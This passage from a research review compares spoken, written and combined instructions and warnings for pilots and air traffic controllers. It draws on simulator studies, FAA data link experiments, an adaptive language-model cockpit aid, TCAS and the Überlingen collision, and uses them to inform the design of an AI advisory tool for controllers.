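| Time looking at the notes or message display | 14% | 11% | 11% | not measured |

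For a message of four items, an error rate of 10% means about one wrong item in every two or three messages, and a rate of 3% means about one in every eight messages. Pilots also followed the instructed heading, altitude and speed most closely with text. Text helped them see other aircraft sooner, but the share they eventually spotted, 79%, did not differ significantly between formats.

With longer messages, pilots deviated more from the instructed heading, altitude and speed, though part of this may simply reflect having more settings to change. They also had less time to look outside. Readback errors tended to rise in every format as messages grew from two items to six, but the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Speech did not reliably fall further behind text as messages grew, although it should have if memory were the only problem. This may be because pilots could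 write down the longer messages.

Pilots looked down for longer when they wrote down a spoken instruction than when they read one. Their glances at the clipboard lasted 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the text display. Helleberg and Wickens think this is why voice delayed the spotting of traffic. One of their flights casts some doubt on that, because pilots without a clipboard still took 36 seconds, closer to the result for voice with notes than for text. The comparison is loose, since this flight always came last and repeated the route of the first, but writing probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

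Voice and text together never did better than text alone. Pilots looked at the instruments just as much in both conditions, but they deviated more from their heading and altitude when they also heard a voice. Helleberg and Wickens attribute this to auditory preemption. Text messages also began with a beep, so any such effect must have come from the speech rather than the onset of a sound. Pilots may have waited for the voice to finish even though they had already read the message. This fits a later experiment by Steelman and colleagues (2013), in which pilots' readbacks took 3.8 seconds less with text alone than with voice alone, and adding speech to the text removed most of that difference. Lack of practice may also explain the result, because Helleberg and Wickens described the combined format to the pilots beforehand but did not let them practise with it.

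The quality of the synthetic voice may have added to the errors. In *Investigating Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Modality Simulated Data Link* (2004), ten people listened to two speech synthesisers in cockpit noise and found one significantly easier to understand than the other. A current synthetic voice might therefore cause fewer errors than the one the flight instructors heard. But it would not help them remember the instructions. Errors doubled when pilots could not take notes, so memory was clearly a large part of the problem.

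### Two experiments in favour of voice

In another experiment from 2003, Wickens, Goh and Helleberg had 12 pilots fly a more realistic simulator and found a modest disadvantage for visual presentation, because pilots spent more time looking down. As in the experiment with flight instructors, presenting the information both visually and aloud brought no benefit.

Pilots in the visual condition got text instructions over data link and also had a cockpit display of the surrounding traffic. Pilots in the voice condition heard about the traffic instead. A traffic display keeps changing and is worth watching, so it probably draws more looks than a line of text that a pilot can read once. The second half of the research supports this, because a model in which pilots look where they expect to find valuable information accounted for 94% of the variation in where they looked. The visual condition's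 disadvantage may therefore come largely from the traffic display. Controllers already have such a display, so reading advice beside Flight 421's label would not add that disadvantage again.

Voice had a larger advantage in a simulation of air taxis, small electric aircraft that would carry passengers around a city. In *Evaluation of Voice vs. Text Communication Modes in Simulated UAM Operations*, Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2024) had six pilots fly circuits of San Francisco with six stops. Controllers sent them instructions to change altitude or speed, either by voice or as text on a tablet strapped to the pilot's leg. Workload on the NASA-TLX was similar, at about 46 for voice and 43 for text. Situation awareness was higher with voice, at 27.2 compared with 22.8 (p = 0.06, which the researchers accepted as significant because the sample was small). Flying the circuit anticlockwise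 instead of clockwise raised the situation awareness score by the same amount.

Pilots left 30% of text messages unanswered on one circuit and 45% on the other, compared with 3% of spoken ones. When they answered, they took an average of 14.5 seconds for text and 1.5 seconds for voice. The tablet made no sound when a message arrived, and if the pilot had opened a map, it hid the message. These figures therefore measure whether pilots noticed silent messages, and are little evidence of how well they understood them. The awareness score came from SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. The pilots were also used to radio and new to text. Strybel and colleagues suspect that looking down at the tablet also reduced awareness, but they did not track the pilots' eyes. They plan to add a sound or show each message on top of the current page.

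### When the text disappears as well

People read text rather than hear it, and text can stay available to reread. Risser (2004), in *Acknowledgement Response and Interference Timing During the Processing of Voice and Datalink ATC Commands*, came close to separating these two differences by showing text only for as long as the same words took to say. The participants were 32 graduate students at a desktop flight simulator. They received one, two or three short commands, such as "change heading 180", acknowledged them, and then set the controls. On most trials they had to do another task for about 14 seconds before they could set the controls, either listening for their callsign in radio chatter or working out how much fuel would remain.

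On average, participants set 89% of the controls correctly and in the right order after one command, 65% after two and 35% after three. Speech and text did not differ significantly on this measure. Text was slightly better when the order did not matter, perhaps because people could read the commands and go over them again in the time it took to hear them once. Text did not have the large advantage it had in the experiment with flight instructors, which suggests that the earlier advantage came mostly from being able to look back at the message. The participants were not pilots and never had to fly by hand, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how professionals would perform.

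Participants set 75% of the controls correctly with no interruption, 60% when interrupted after acknowledging the commands, and 55% when interrupted before. The fuel calculation reduced accuracy more than the radio chatter did, especially for commands that participants had read. Risser attributes this to the extra step of turning written words into inner speech, which a calculation can disrupt. Over a real data link, the message would still be on the display after the calculation, but pilots often turn to another task before answering, so the result is a reason not to remove text too soon.

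When given two or three written commands, participants set more controls correctly if they acknowledged the commands by pressing a button than if they read them back aloud. This is evidence against the idea that repeating a message fixes it in memory. Risser argues that speaking competes with the commands for verbal memory. Participants repeated 2,942 commands correctly but failed to set 454 (15%) of them properly. Helleberg and Wickens had pilots read everything back aloud, including text, whereas data link normally lets them press a key. Their experiment may therefore understate how well text works in practice.

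### Why the experiments disagree

Message length and note-taking explain part of the disagreement. The air taxi pilots received changes of altitude or speed, which are easy to remember, so they gained little from text that stayed on the tablet. The flight instructors had to handle up to six items. They forgot a fifth of what they heard when they didn't take notes, but taking notes meant they spent more time looking down.

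Display position probably explains less than it seems to. When Steelman and colleagues moved the text from beside the instrument panel to a console, it made only a modest difference to any measure, although a tablet on the leg is a poor place for text and laboratory work on tracking found that performance was clearly worse with distant displays. Voice gave their pilots an extra 3 to 3.5 seconds of head-up time per minute. In the experiment with flight instructors, text gave more head-up time, by three percentage points, or about two seconds per minute. Neither difference is large enough on its own to decide between voice and text. A missing alert sound could easily explain why a third of messages went unanswered.

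Pilots on a shared radio frequency hear instructions to other aircraft and can learn where those aircraft are going, a benefit that these comparisons mostly leave out. The air taxi simulation contained no other traffic, so overheard messages cannot explain why pilots reported better awareness with voice. In service, pilots could lose this information if instructions moved to data link. A synthetic voice that advised one controller privately would not provide it either, because the benefit comes from sharing a frequency.

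The studies also measured different things. Helleberg and Wickens scored readbacks, flight path and the time to see traffic, and pilots did better with text on all three. Strybel and colleagues found that pilots acknowledged messages faster and rated their own awareness higher with voice. These results are compatible, because a pilot can acknowledge a message within two seconds and still get the altitude wrong.

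### From an instruction to advice

A pilot normally has to carry out a controller's instruction, so an accurate readback is a good measure of success. It is a poor measure for AI advice, because a controller can repeat "right twenty degrees" perfectly without having checked whether the turn brings Flight 421 close to a third aircraft. None of these experiments tested whether people could spot a bad instruction.

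The finding about memory does carry over, and probably applies more strongly to advice. To judge the proposed turn, the controller has to remember it while looking at other tracks and estimating where they lead. That resembles the fuel calculation in Risser's experiment, which was the more damaging of the two interruptions. Forgetting the advice matters much less if the controller can look back at it. This is a reason to keep advice with more than one part on the screen, and to speak it one part at a time if it must be spoken. A tool can also replay a message at the press of a key, whereas a pilot who asks a controller to repeat one takes up the radio.

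The problems caused by looking down mostly do not apply to a controller in a radar room, who has no outside view to watch. The air taxi pilots' missed messages are more relevant, since a controller could also overlook a silent message hidden behind another window on the screen.

A controller can also mishear spoken advice, and a readback will not catch that error because it only checks what the pilot heard. Suppose the tool advises "flight level three three zero" and the controller hears "three five zero". The controller radios the wrong level, and the pilot reads it back correctly. If the tool also displays "FL330" beside Flight 421, the controller can see the difference before the aircraft changes altitude.

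## Speech and text together, and displays that switch between them

A redundant display gives the same message in speech and in text or graphics. For example, a controller might hear "flight level three three zero" and also see "FL330" beside Flight 421. The speech gets the controller's attention and the text stays on the screen, but the speech interrupts even when the text would have been enough. In two experiments for the FAA, adding speech to text brought small and uncertain benefits. In a third, adding text or icons to speech helped pilots a great deal with long messages.

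### What a second copy adds

Most benefits of a redundant display don't require the full message in both speech and text. A tone can announce that a message has arrived, and text alone can keep it available. Only cross-checking needs the full message in both forms, because it depends on the controller being unlikely to mishear and misread the same number.

Cross-checking seems to achieve less than it could. Helleberg and Wickens's flight instructors had readback error rates of 10% with voice, 3% with text and 4% with both. If the errors with voice and text were independent, and the instructors noticed every mismatch, the rate with both would be only about 0.3%. They may have relied on one format and ignored the other, or made slips while speaking, which a second copy of the message does little to prevent.

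Reading is also faster than listening. If the advice about Flight 421 includes a descent and a reduction in speed, the controller finishes reading it four seconds before the voice stops. While reading, the controller hears a different part of the sentence, so the two compete. The controller then has to wait for the voice to finish or act while it is still talking. This fits a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, in which redundant messages made people slower but more accurate.

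### A full sentence or a short cue

A designer can keep the spoken alert and drop most of the sentence. The tool could say "Conflict, Flight four two one" and print "right 20°" beside the aircraft's label. Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues (2015), in *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*, suggest that researchers explore this for cockpits, with phrases such as "New route clearance received in Data Comm". (Data Comm is the FAA's name for data link.)

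The cue about Flight 421 takes about 2 seconds however long the advice is, while the full three-part sentence takes 11. The controller does not have to memorise a heading or altitude and, unlike with a tone, knows which aircraft to look at.

The drawback is that the controller has to look at the screen, though this is a small burden in a radar room. A pilot about to land may be better off hearing the whole message, provided it is short. None of the experiments in this section compared a short spoken cue with full duplication, so the argument for the cue depends on these timings and on what is known about memory.

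### Reading text messages aloud to pilots

In 1998, the US National Research Council recommended that data link systems offer synthetic speech alongside text, because text alone could keep pilots looking down at a display. Congress required the FAA to respond, and the agency funded two simulator experiments.

Lennertz and colleagues described the first in an earlier report with the same title, *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (2012). They had 32 pilots, aged 19 to 28, fly a Cessna 172 trainer alone and by hand. Each pilot made two flights of about 30 minutes. On one, controllers' messages appeared only as text on a tablet strapped to the pilot's knee. On the other, a synthetic voice also read each message aloud.

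For the second experiment, Lennertz and colleagues put 16 two-person airline crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each crew flew the same hour-long route from New York towards Cleveland twice on autopilot, once with text alone and once with text and speech. On each flight, they received about 20 messages on a small screen with a keypad that they also used for other tasks.

In both experiments, a chime announced every message, including those that came only as text. The results therefore measure what spoken words add after a tone has alerted the pilot. In the 737, the voice started only after a pilot opened the message, which typically took at least three key presses, so speech could not have helped those crews notice a message.

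| Effect of adding speech to text | Pilots alone in a Cessna | Airline crews in a 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the message display | Less | No difference in total |
| Acting too early on a conditional clearance | Possibly less often | No test |
| Answering a similar call sign | No more often | No systematic analysis |
| Obeying a message that a controller had cancelled | No more often | One crew of eight, compared with none of eight |
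| Time to acknowledge a message | Mixed | About 2 s longer (p = 0.07) |

In the 737 report, speech did not reduce the share of the flight that pilots spent looking at the message display, although the abstract lists less head-down time as one of its benefits. The pilot in charge of communication looked at the display for 13% of the flight with or without speech, and both pilots looked at it simultaneously for 7% in either case. With speech, these shared glances were 0.92 seconds shorter on average, but there were more of them. Shorter glances may still be safer, since the instruments go unwatched for less time at a stretch.

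The procedure also favoured speech, because Lennertz and colleagues asked both pilots to read each message when it came only as text, but only one of them to read it when the voice was on. Total looking time still didn't fall. The Cessna pilots probably gained more because they were flying by hand with nobody to share the work, so hearing a message let them keep their eyes on the instruments or the window.

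### Errors that speech might prevent or cause

A conditional clearance tells a pilot to do something later, and pilots sometimes do it immediately or forget it. In the Cessna experiment, the message was "At Ormond VOR climb to 3,000" (Ormond VOR is a radio beacon on the route). Lennertz and colleagues concluded only that speech "may have" prevented some pilots from climbing early. Each pilot received one such message per flight, so the evidence is limited. In the 737 experiment, they did not analyse whether crews followed their clearances correctly.

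The cancelled message more closely resembles outdated AI advice. A controller's voice told the pilots to disregard a message that had not yet arrived, and the message appeared in the cockpit 30 seconds later. Hearing the message as well as seeing it might have made pilots more inclined to obey it. One crew in the 737, which had speech, handled the message wrongly. The voice that cancelled the message was also different from that of the controller they had been talking to, which may have confused them.

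With eight crews in each condition, this test could have detected only a very large effect. Even if an interface misled 30% of crews, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no errors among eight crews. The result does not justify leaving outdated advice on a screen or having a voice read it out.

One concern was that pilots who expect a voice to read out their messages might respond to an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. The Cessna pilots flew as "345 Echo Romeo" and heard a controller talking to "354 Echo Romeo", but they were no more likely to respond by mistake with speech than without it. The 737 crews also heard similar call signs, but Lennertz and colleagues did not have the resources to review all the video and count the errors.

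### The cost in time and noise

For messages that required no change to the controls, 24 of the 32 Cessna pilots acknowledged faster with text alone, by an average of 3.1 seconds. The other eight were faster with speech, by an average of 10.7 seconds. The overall averages were therefore almost identical (10.2 seconds for text and 9.9 for speech), although a rank-based test significantly favoured text. Times also varied much more with text alone. One explanation is that speech makes most pilots wait for the voice to finish but prevents the occasional long delay when a pilot hears the chime but leaves the message unread. For urgent advice, avoiding those long delays could matter more than responding three seconds sooner.

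When a message required a change of heading or altitude, speech made no significant overall difference to how soon the Cessna pilots acknowledged the message, started the manoeuvre or completed it. In an earlier experiment by Lu, Wickens and colleagues, airline pilots responded faster to text with speech (5.6 seconds) than to text alone (9.9 seconds). Lennertz and colleagues think differences in procedure may explain why their crews were slower with speech.

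The 737 crews started the synthetic voice while someone was talking on the radio significantly more often than they waited for the radio to go quiet. Lennertz and colleagues took this as a good sign because it suggested that radio traffic did not delay the crews. But it also meant the synthetic voice played over live radio calls, and the researchers did not systematically check what the crews missed. A real cockpit would be noisier, because the simulator had no spoken collision or ground-proximity warnings.

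Only one crew silenced the voice. During a 19-second weather message, the longest in the set, one pilot muttered "shut up" and pressed the mute key. The crew then failed to acknowledge the message, and less than a minute later the pilot explained that he had pressed mute instead of the accept key. A designer could prevent this slip by moving the key, but 19 seconds is still a long time to listen to a message already on the screen.

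Speech did not reduce the crews' reliance on text either. They printed about five messages per flight in both conditions, and went back to earlier pages of long messages equally often. Some were used to printing messages at their own airlines, which may have hidden a benefit of speech. Most pilots still preferred both formats together. All seven who preferred text alone came from major airlines, and Lennertz and colleagues suggest that these pilots may be more wary of adding sound to an already noisy cockpit.

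### Adding text or icons to a spoken instruction

In small aircraft, most instructions still arrive by radio, so a designer might keep the voice and add a visual display. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a set of icons for this purpose in *ATCion*, with help from pilots and a controller. Each panel shows an icon for the action, such as an aircraft at a line for "hold short", along with the action's name in text and the details beside the icon.

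They tested the icons on 12 pilots, who flew approaches and landings in virtual reality. The pilots ranged from students to one with 1,300 hours in command, and half had fewer than about 90 hours. Each pilot flew with voice alone, with voice and text, and with voice and icons. The text and icons appeared just above the instrument panel two seconds after the voice began and stayed until the next instruction. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of key terms that pilots read back correctly, and a long message is one with more than four key terms.

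| | Voice alone | Voice and text | Voice and icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all messages | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy, short messages | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long messages | 49% | 78% | 79% |
| Delay before readback | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Most of the improvement was on long messages. With voice alone, pilots read back about half the terms in a long message, significantly fewer than in a short one. With text or icons, the difference between long and short messages was not significant. Neither the delay before the readback started nor the steadiness of the flying differed significantly between conditions.

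Pilots were significantly more accurate with icons than with voice alone across all messages, but there is little evidence that icons were better than text. The gap between icons and text was one percentage point for long messages and four for short ones. Out of 60 messages in each condition, pilots failed to read back three with text and none with icons. If those three scored zero, they could account for the whole difference. Pilots rated icons as more helpful for remembering instructions, but one complained that the icons were in a different order from the spoken words, which would make it harder to follow both at once.

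The panel was still visible during the readback, so pilots could read the answer from it. Their accuracy shows the value of a lasting record but is weak evidence that they understood the instruction. The visual aids were always correct because Lyu and colleagues had prepared them in advance. A real system would probably have to use speech recognition to produce them from radio calls, and displaying a wrong altitude in large type could be worse than displaying none. Each pilot heard only one long message per condition, and the flights included no emergencies.

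Even so, the contrast with the FAA experiments makes sense. Text adds a message that stays on the screen after the speech has ended. Speech added to text mainly provides an alert, which the FAA pilots already got from a chime. For advice about Flight 421, this favours displaying the text first, then adding only enough speech to reliably get the controller's attention.

### AdaptiveCoPilot: choosing a channel from brain signals

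Several of the 737 pilots wanted a switch for the synthetic voice. One would have turned it on when tired, and some thought it would help in cruise but distract them during a descent. An adaptive system turns the voice on and off automatically.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that switches between speech and text in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. It guides pilots through part of the pre-flight checklist. A band of sensors under the headset shines near-infrared light into the forehead and measures how much the tissue absorbs. This indicates changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which the researchers use to estimate mental effort.

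The system filters the signal in ten-second stretches to remove the effects of movement, breathing and heartbeat. Three classifiers then estimate the load on working memory, attention and perception, each as "underload", "optimal" or "overload". Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, receives these estimates along with the pilot's current task and where the pilot is looking. Its instructions include some worked examples and 28 rules for adapting the guidance. The model chooses which channels to use and how much detail to give, and writes out its reasons.

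The guidance can be speech, a text window, or a ghostly hand pointing at the correct control. Under the rules, an overloaded pilot gets visual cues alone or with very brief speech. An underloaded pilot gets more detail and a combination of formats to keep them engaged. A pilot with an optimal workload gets a mix of visual and spoken prompts.

### What eight pilots did with it

Eight pilots each completed a nine-part checklist under three conditions. In one, they had only the paper checklist and a display for correcting errors. In another, the system gave guidance in a randomly chosen format. In the third, it adapted the format and content to the pilot's estimated state.

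| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with no guidance | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the "optimal" state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the "optimal" state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the "optimal" state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference (p = 0.30) | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |

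The abstract and conclusion both describe shorter completion times as a benefit of adaptive guidance. Times did tend to be shorter, but with these p-values the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues report that pilots made more errors with adaptive guidance than without it. They state this in the text, the discussion and the caption of the error graph, but the ratio they give for "adaptive vs baseline" is 0.644, which taken literally means 36% fewer errors with adaptive guidance. Their other comparisons use the adaptive condition as the reference, so the ratio is almost certainly errors without guidance divided by errors with it. On that reading, pilots made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance (1 ÷ 0.644 = 1.55). The researchers suspect that pilots became complacent when the system told them what to do next.

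The brain measurements are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Wen and colleagues report values below 0.001 for memory and perception, but the classifiers produce ten estimates a second from overlapping stretches of data. If the analysis counted each estimate as a separate observation, as the very small standard errors suggest, it greatly overstated the strength of the evidence from eight pilots. Some recordings from two of the pilots were also unusable. The researchers used the same classifiers both to steer the guidance and to score its success. Spending more time in the "optimal" state is of little benefit if pilots make more errors in it.

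Random guidance is the most useful comparison because it separates the effect of adapting the guidance from the effect of having help at all. Adapting made no detectable difference to errors or time, and random guidance did better on perception. Wen and colleagues also found that the language model confused attention with perception and had trouble choosing suitable guidance for either. Pilots liked the system in interviews, but the two Black Hawk experts thought it was suited to training rather than routine flights by experienced crews.

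### Overloaded eyes or overloaded ears

According to multiple resource theory, the better channel depends on whether the eyes or the ears are overloaded, so the theory doesn't support a general rule of using visual cues under overload. Because completing a checklist involves a lot of looking, the theory would favour speech on this dimension.

The rule is easier to defend for the ghostly hand, which appears at the control the pilot needs to find. It shortens the visual search and adds no words to process while the pilot reads the checklist. That argument doesn't extend to a text window, or to advice in the corner of a radar display. It also doesn't fit everything said by the three experts whom Wen and colleagues interviewed while designing the system. They said that during take-off, experienced pilots may find repeated visual cues distracting and often need only a spoken prompt.

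The three classifiers can't determine whether to use speech or text, because none of them distinguishes sight from hearing. Text would probably be better for a controller overloaded by several pilots calling in quick succession, and a short spoken cue for one overloaded by a crowded radar picture, but the classifier might label both as an overload of perception. The ten-second window is also too long to follow a radio exchange, since a readback may be over before the system detects it. And if advice keeps switching between speech and text, controllers can't learn where to expect it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected changes can confuse people.

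A controller's tool could get some of the information it needs without measuring the brain, because it can detect when someone is transmitting on the radio. It could print "right 20°" beside Flight 421 immediately and hold the spoken cue until the frequency is quiet. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but in the running example the delay would make little difference. Even if the controller missed the text and waited ten seconds for the cue, the closest distance between Flight 421 and Flight 27 would fall only from 9.8 to about 9.5 nautical miles.

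## Warnings and monitoring by ear when the eyes are elsewhere

Delaying a spoken cue by ten seconds does little harm when a conflict is minutes away, but a collision warning may leave the pilot little more than half a minute to act. An operator may also need an alarm because they have stopped watching what is going wrong. Designers usually choose sound for these cases. In most experiments, sound speeds up the response, though the time saved ranges from a few hundredths of a second to more than two seconds. Much of the variation depends on what information the sound conveys.

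### From the alarm to the response

To respond to a warning, people have to notice it, understand it, look in the right place, decide what to do and then do it. Tones, speech and visual alerts help with different steps.

| Step | Tone | Speech | Visual alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Helps wherever the person is looking | Helps wherever the person is looking | Helps if it is near where the person is looking |
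| Understanding | Helps if each hazard has its own sound | Can name the hazard | Can name the hazard |
| Looking | Helps little, unless it comes from the right direction | Helps if it names an aircraft or a direction | Can mark the exact place |
| Deciding | Helps only if it stands for a fixed action | Helps if it gives an order | Helps if it shows an order |
| Acting | No help | Can call for a stronger response | Can show how far to go |

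A spoken order such as "climb" leaves the listener almost nothing to decide, which is its main advantage in an emergency, but it also removes the moment when a person might spot a bad order. An instruction to a controller such as "Turn Flight four two one right twenty degrees" has the same drawback, though the controller has time to check it.

### TCAS: an order by ear and a target by eye

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last defence against hitting another aircraft. It works independently of air traffic control, using signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to estimate the time left before the closest approach. This is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 51 seconds.

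TCAS warns pilots in two stages. It first issues a traffic advisory, with the spoken words "traffic, traffic" and a yellow circle on a display. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The vertical speed indicator then shows the target rate of climb or descent in green and the rates to avoid in red. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units normally coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

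The TCAS order "Climb, climb" takes about a second to say. According to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), TCAS assumes that pilots start the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half for a stronger order such as "increase descent". The voice gets the pilot's attention and gives the direction, but two words cannot convey how steep the climb should be. The instrument is a redundant display of the direction, and it also shows whether the climb is steep enough.

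If nobody turned Flight 421 or Flight 27, and TCAS gave its order 36 seconds before they met, the aircraft would be 6.8 nautical miles apart when the pilots heard it. That would be almost four and a half minutes after the AI tool first advised the controller.

### Überlingen: two voices and one decision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on tracks crossing at about a right angle. TCAS issued its instructions 36 seconds before they were predicted to meet. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

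| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The controller finishes; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | A spoken alert, "conflict, conflict", sounds once in the control room |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
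| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is to their right; it is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the order and descended. In the Tupolev, the instructor in command had ordered a descent before the controller finished speaking. When TCAS then issued a climb command, the copilot pointed this out, and the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether they should descend. The controller's second call ended the discussion, and the aircraft kept descending.

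The Tupolev crew had therefore heard the TCAS order and understood the word, but they made the wrong decision about which order to obey. They also had a screen, and it did not help. The BFU assumes that the vertical speed needle stayed in the red band from the first order until the collision.

TCAS was speaking too, so the instructor's choice does not show that pilots follow a voice over a display. The BFU suggests other reasons for the choice. The instructor may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that TCAS would normally send the other aircraft the opposite way. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The controller had the advantage of speaking first, and spoke with an urgency that made the instruction more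 convincing.

The controller's mistake about direction shows how speech can make people look in the wrong place. The instructor apparently searched the sky to the right. Nine seconds before the collision, the instructor asked where the other aircraft was, and the copilot, who had kept it in sight, said it was on the left. Even a correct direction would have helped only a little, because at night neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye until the last few seconds.

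Radio also limited what each party could learn. The Boeing crew could not report their descent until the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the TCAS order. By then the controller was dealing with a third aircraft at another workstation and did not hear the report. The controller also could not see the descent in time, because the radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds.

Nobody in the control room heard the spoken warning "conflict, conflict". It sounded once, between the controller's two calls, and nobody had to acknowledge it. The BFU doubts that hearing it would have changed much, because the controller had already acted and believed the problem was solved. A visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, but maintenance had taken it out of service that night and the controller did not know. The visual alert would have been more useful mainly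 because it would have come two minutes earlier, and that timing did not depend on whether the alert was seen or heard.

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and two airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, under US rules at the time of Überlingen, pilots were clearly supposed to follow TCAS in a disagreement, while ICAO's rules did not address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that TCAS orders take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain. An AI tool that speaks orders would need an equally clear rule, and operators would have to know it before the first disagreement.

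### What one spoken word saved 77 controllers

Controllers in Ireland used a system that sounded the same four beeps for three dangers: two aircraft in conflict, an aircraft too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. The beeps helped them notice a problem but not understand it. Kearney, Li and Lin (2016), in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response to Conflict*, tested an alert of the same length in which a synthetic voice repeating "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace" replaced the middle two beeps.

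The 77 qualified controllers looked at three radar screenshots, each with 18 aircraft. When the alert sounded, they had to mark the aircraft that had caused it. For 38 of them the alert was only beeps, and for the other 39 it included the word. Response time ran from the onset of the alert to the correct response.

| Danger | Beeps alone | Beeps and a word | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft in conflict | 5.18 s | 2.56 s | 2.62 s |
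| Aircraft too low | 3.71 s | 2.78 s | 0.93 s |
| Restricted airspace | 3.09 s | 2.68 s | 0.41 s |

The word cut the average response time across the three dangers from 3.96 to 2.67 seconds. Controllers with more than ten years' experience were no faster than the others with either alert.

The spoken word helped most with conflict alerts. Kearney and colleagues suggest that this is because the radar display did not label conflicts, as it did low-altitude and restricted-airspace alerts, and because controllers had to find two aircraft rather than one. If so, much of the gain came from supplying information missing from the screen, and printing "conflict" beside the two aircraft might have had a similar effect. The experiment did not test a better label without sound, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from speech.

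The word also made slow responses rarer. With beeps alone, the standard deviation of response times to the conflict alert was about 2.5 seconds for less experienced controllers and 3.7 seconds for the others. With the word, it was about 0.7 seconds for both groups. Because a warning system has to work for the slowest response as well as the average one, this may matter more than the average improvement of 2.6 seconds, which is only 3% of the roughly 90 seconds' notice the real conflict alert gives.

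Kearney and colleagues conclude that the spoken alert improved situation awareness at all three of Endsley's levels, but they measured only response time. Finding the right aircraft sooner suggests better perception and perhaps better understanding, but it is little evidence of better anticipation. The controllers also had no live traffic to manage and no pilots to talk to, and they knew that an alert was about to sound, so noticing it took almost no effort.

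### A tone and a flash under visual load

Multiple resource theory predicts that sound should gain an advantage as the eyes get busier. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals*, found the opposite in a very simple task. They gave 24 young commercial pilots a warning on the left or right, which was a small black rectangle, a tone in one ear, or both. A tenth of a second later, a red circle appeared on the left or right, and the pilots pressed a key to show which side it was on.

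In a second experiment, the pilots also had to watch a stream of letters that changed ten times a second in the centre of the screen, and press a key when a digit appeared. Peng and colleagues excluded two pilots who did poorly on the digit task and analysed data from the remaining 22.

| Warning | Response to the circle, low visual load | Response to the circle, high visual load |
|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 253 ms | 272 ms |
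| Tone alone | 224 ms | 265 ms |
| Flash and tone together | 217 ms | 244 ms |

When the pilots had little to look at, they responded 29 milliseconds faster to the tone than to the flash. Under high load the difference shrank to 7 milliseconds, which the paper reports as not significant, and pilots responded significantly faster to the tone and flash together than to either alone. Accuracy with the combined signal was slightly lower, at 96.8% compared with 98.7% for the flash, but the combination still performed better when Peng and colleagues divided response time by the proportion of correct answers.

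One possible reason is that demanding visual work also leaves less attention for sounds. The result supports using both senses for an urgent warning, and casts doubt on the idea that a tone alone is better when the eyes are overloaded. It doesn't settle how a pilot would respond to a real alarm, because the pilots were reacting to the circle, not the warning, and had nothing to understand or decide. The 29-millisecond difference is also tiny compared with the five seconds that TCAS allows for a response.

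### Taking over an automated train

A takeover request tells a person to resume control from automation. Someone who has been supervising a train may have little idea why the request has come, so the warning has to help them understand the situation as well as notice the request. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, studied such warnings using a simulated train running at 350 kilometres an hour. Their 48 participants, mostly students, were not train drivers but had a week's training.

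All participants saw the most urgent warning on the cab's screens and on a flashing red light strip at head height. One group of 12 also heard beeps, another felt the seat vibrate, a third got both, and the fourth got neither. Takeover time ran from the start of the warning to the participant's first takeover action.

With lights and screens alone, this took 3.01 seconds on average. Beeps cut the average to 2.44 seconds, a significant difference. At that speed, the train travels about 55 metres in the 0.57 seconds saved. That is a small part of the distance a high-speed train needs to stop, which is 3.7 kilometres even from 270 kilometres an hour, but it could still matter if something is on the line.

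Vibration brought no significant improvement. People whose seats vibrated moved their eyes about four times before taking over, instead of three. Jing and colleagues think the vibration made them tense. Another explanation is that a vibrating seat signals a problem without indicating where to look, but this can't be the whole explanation because beeps don't indicate where to look either.

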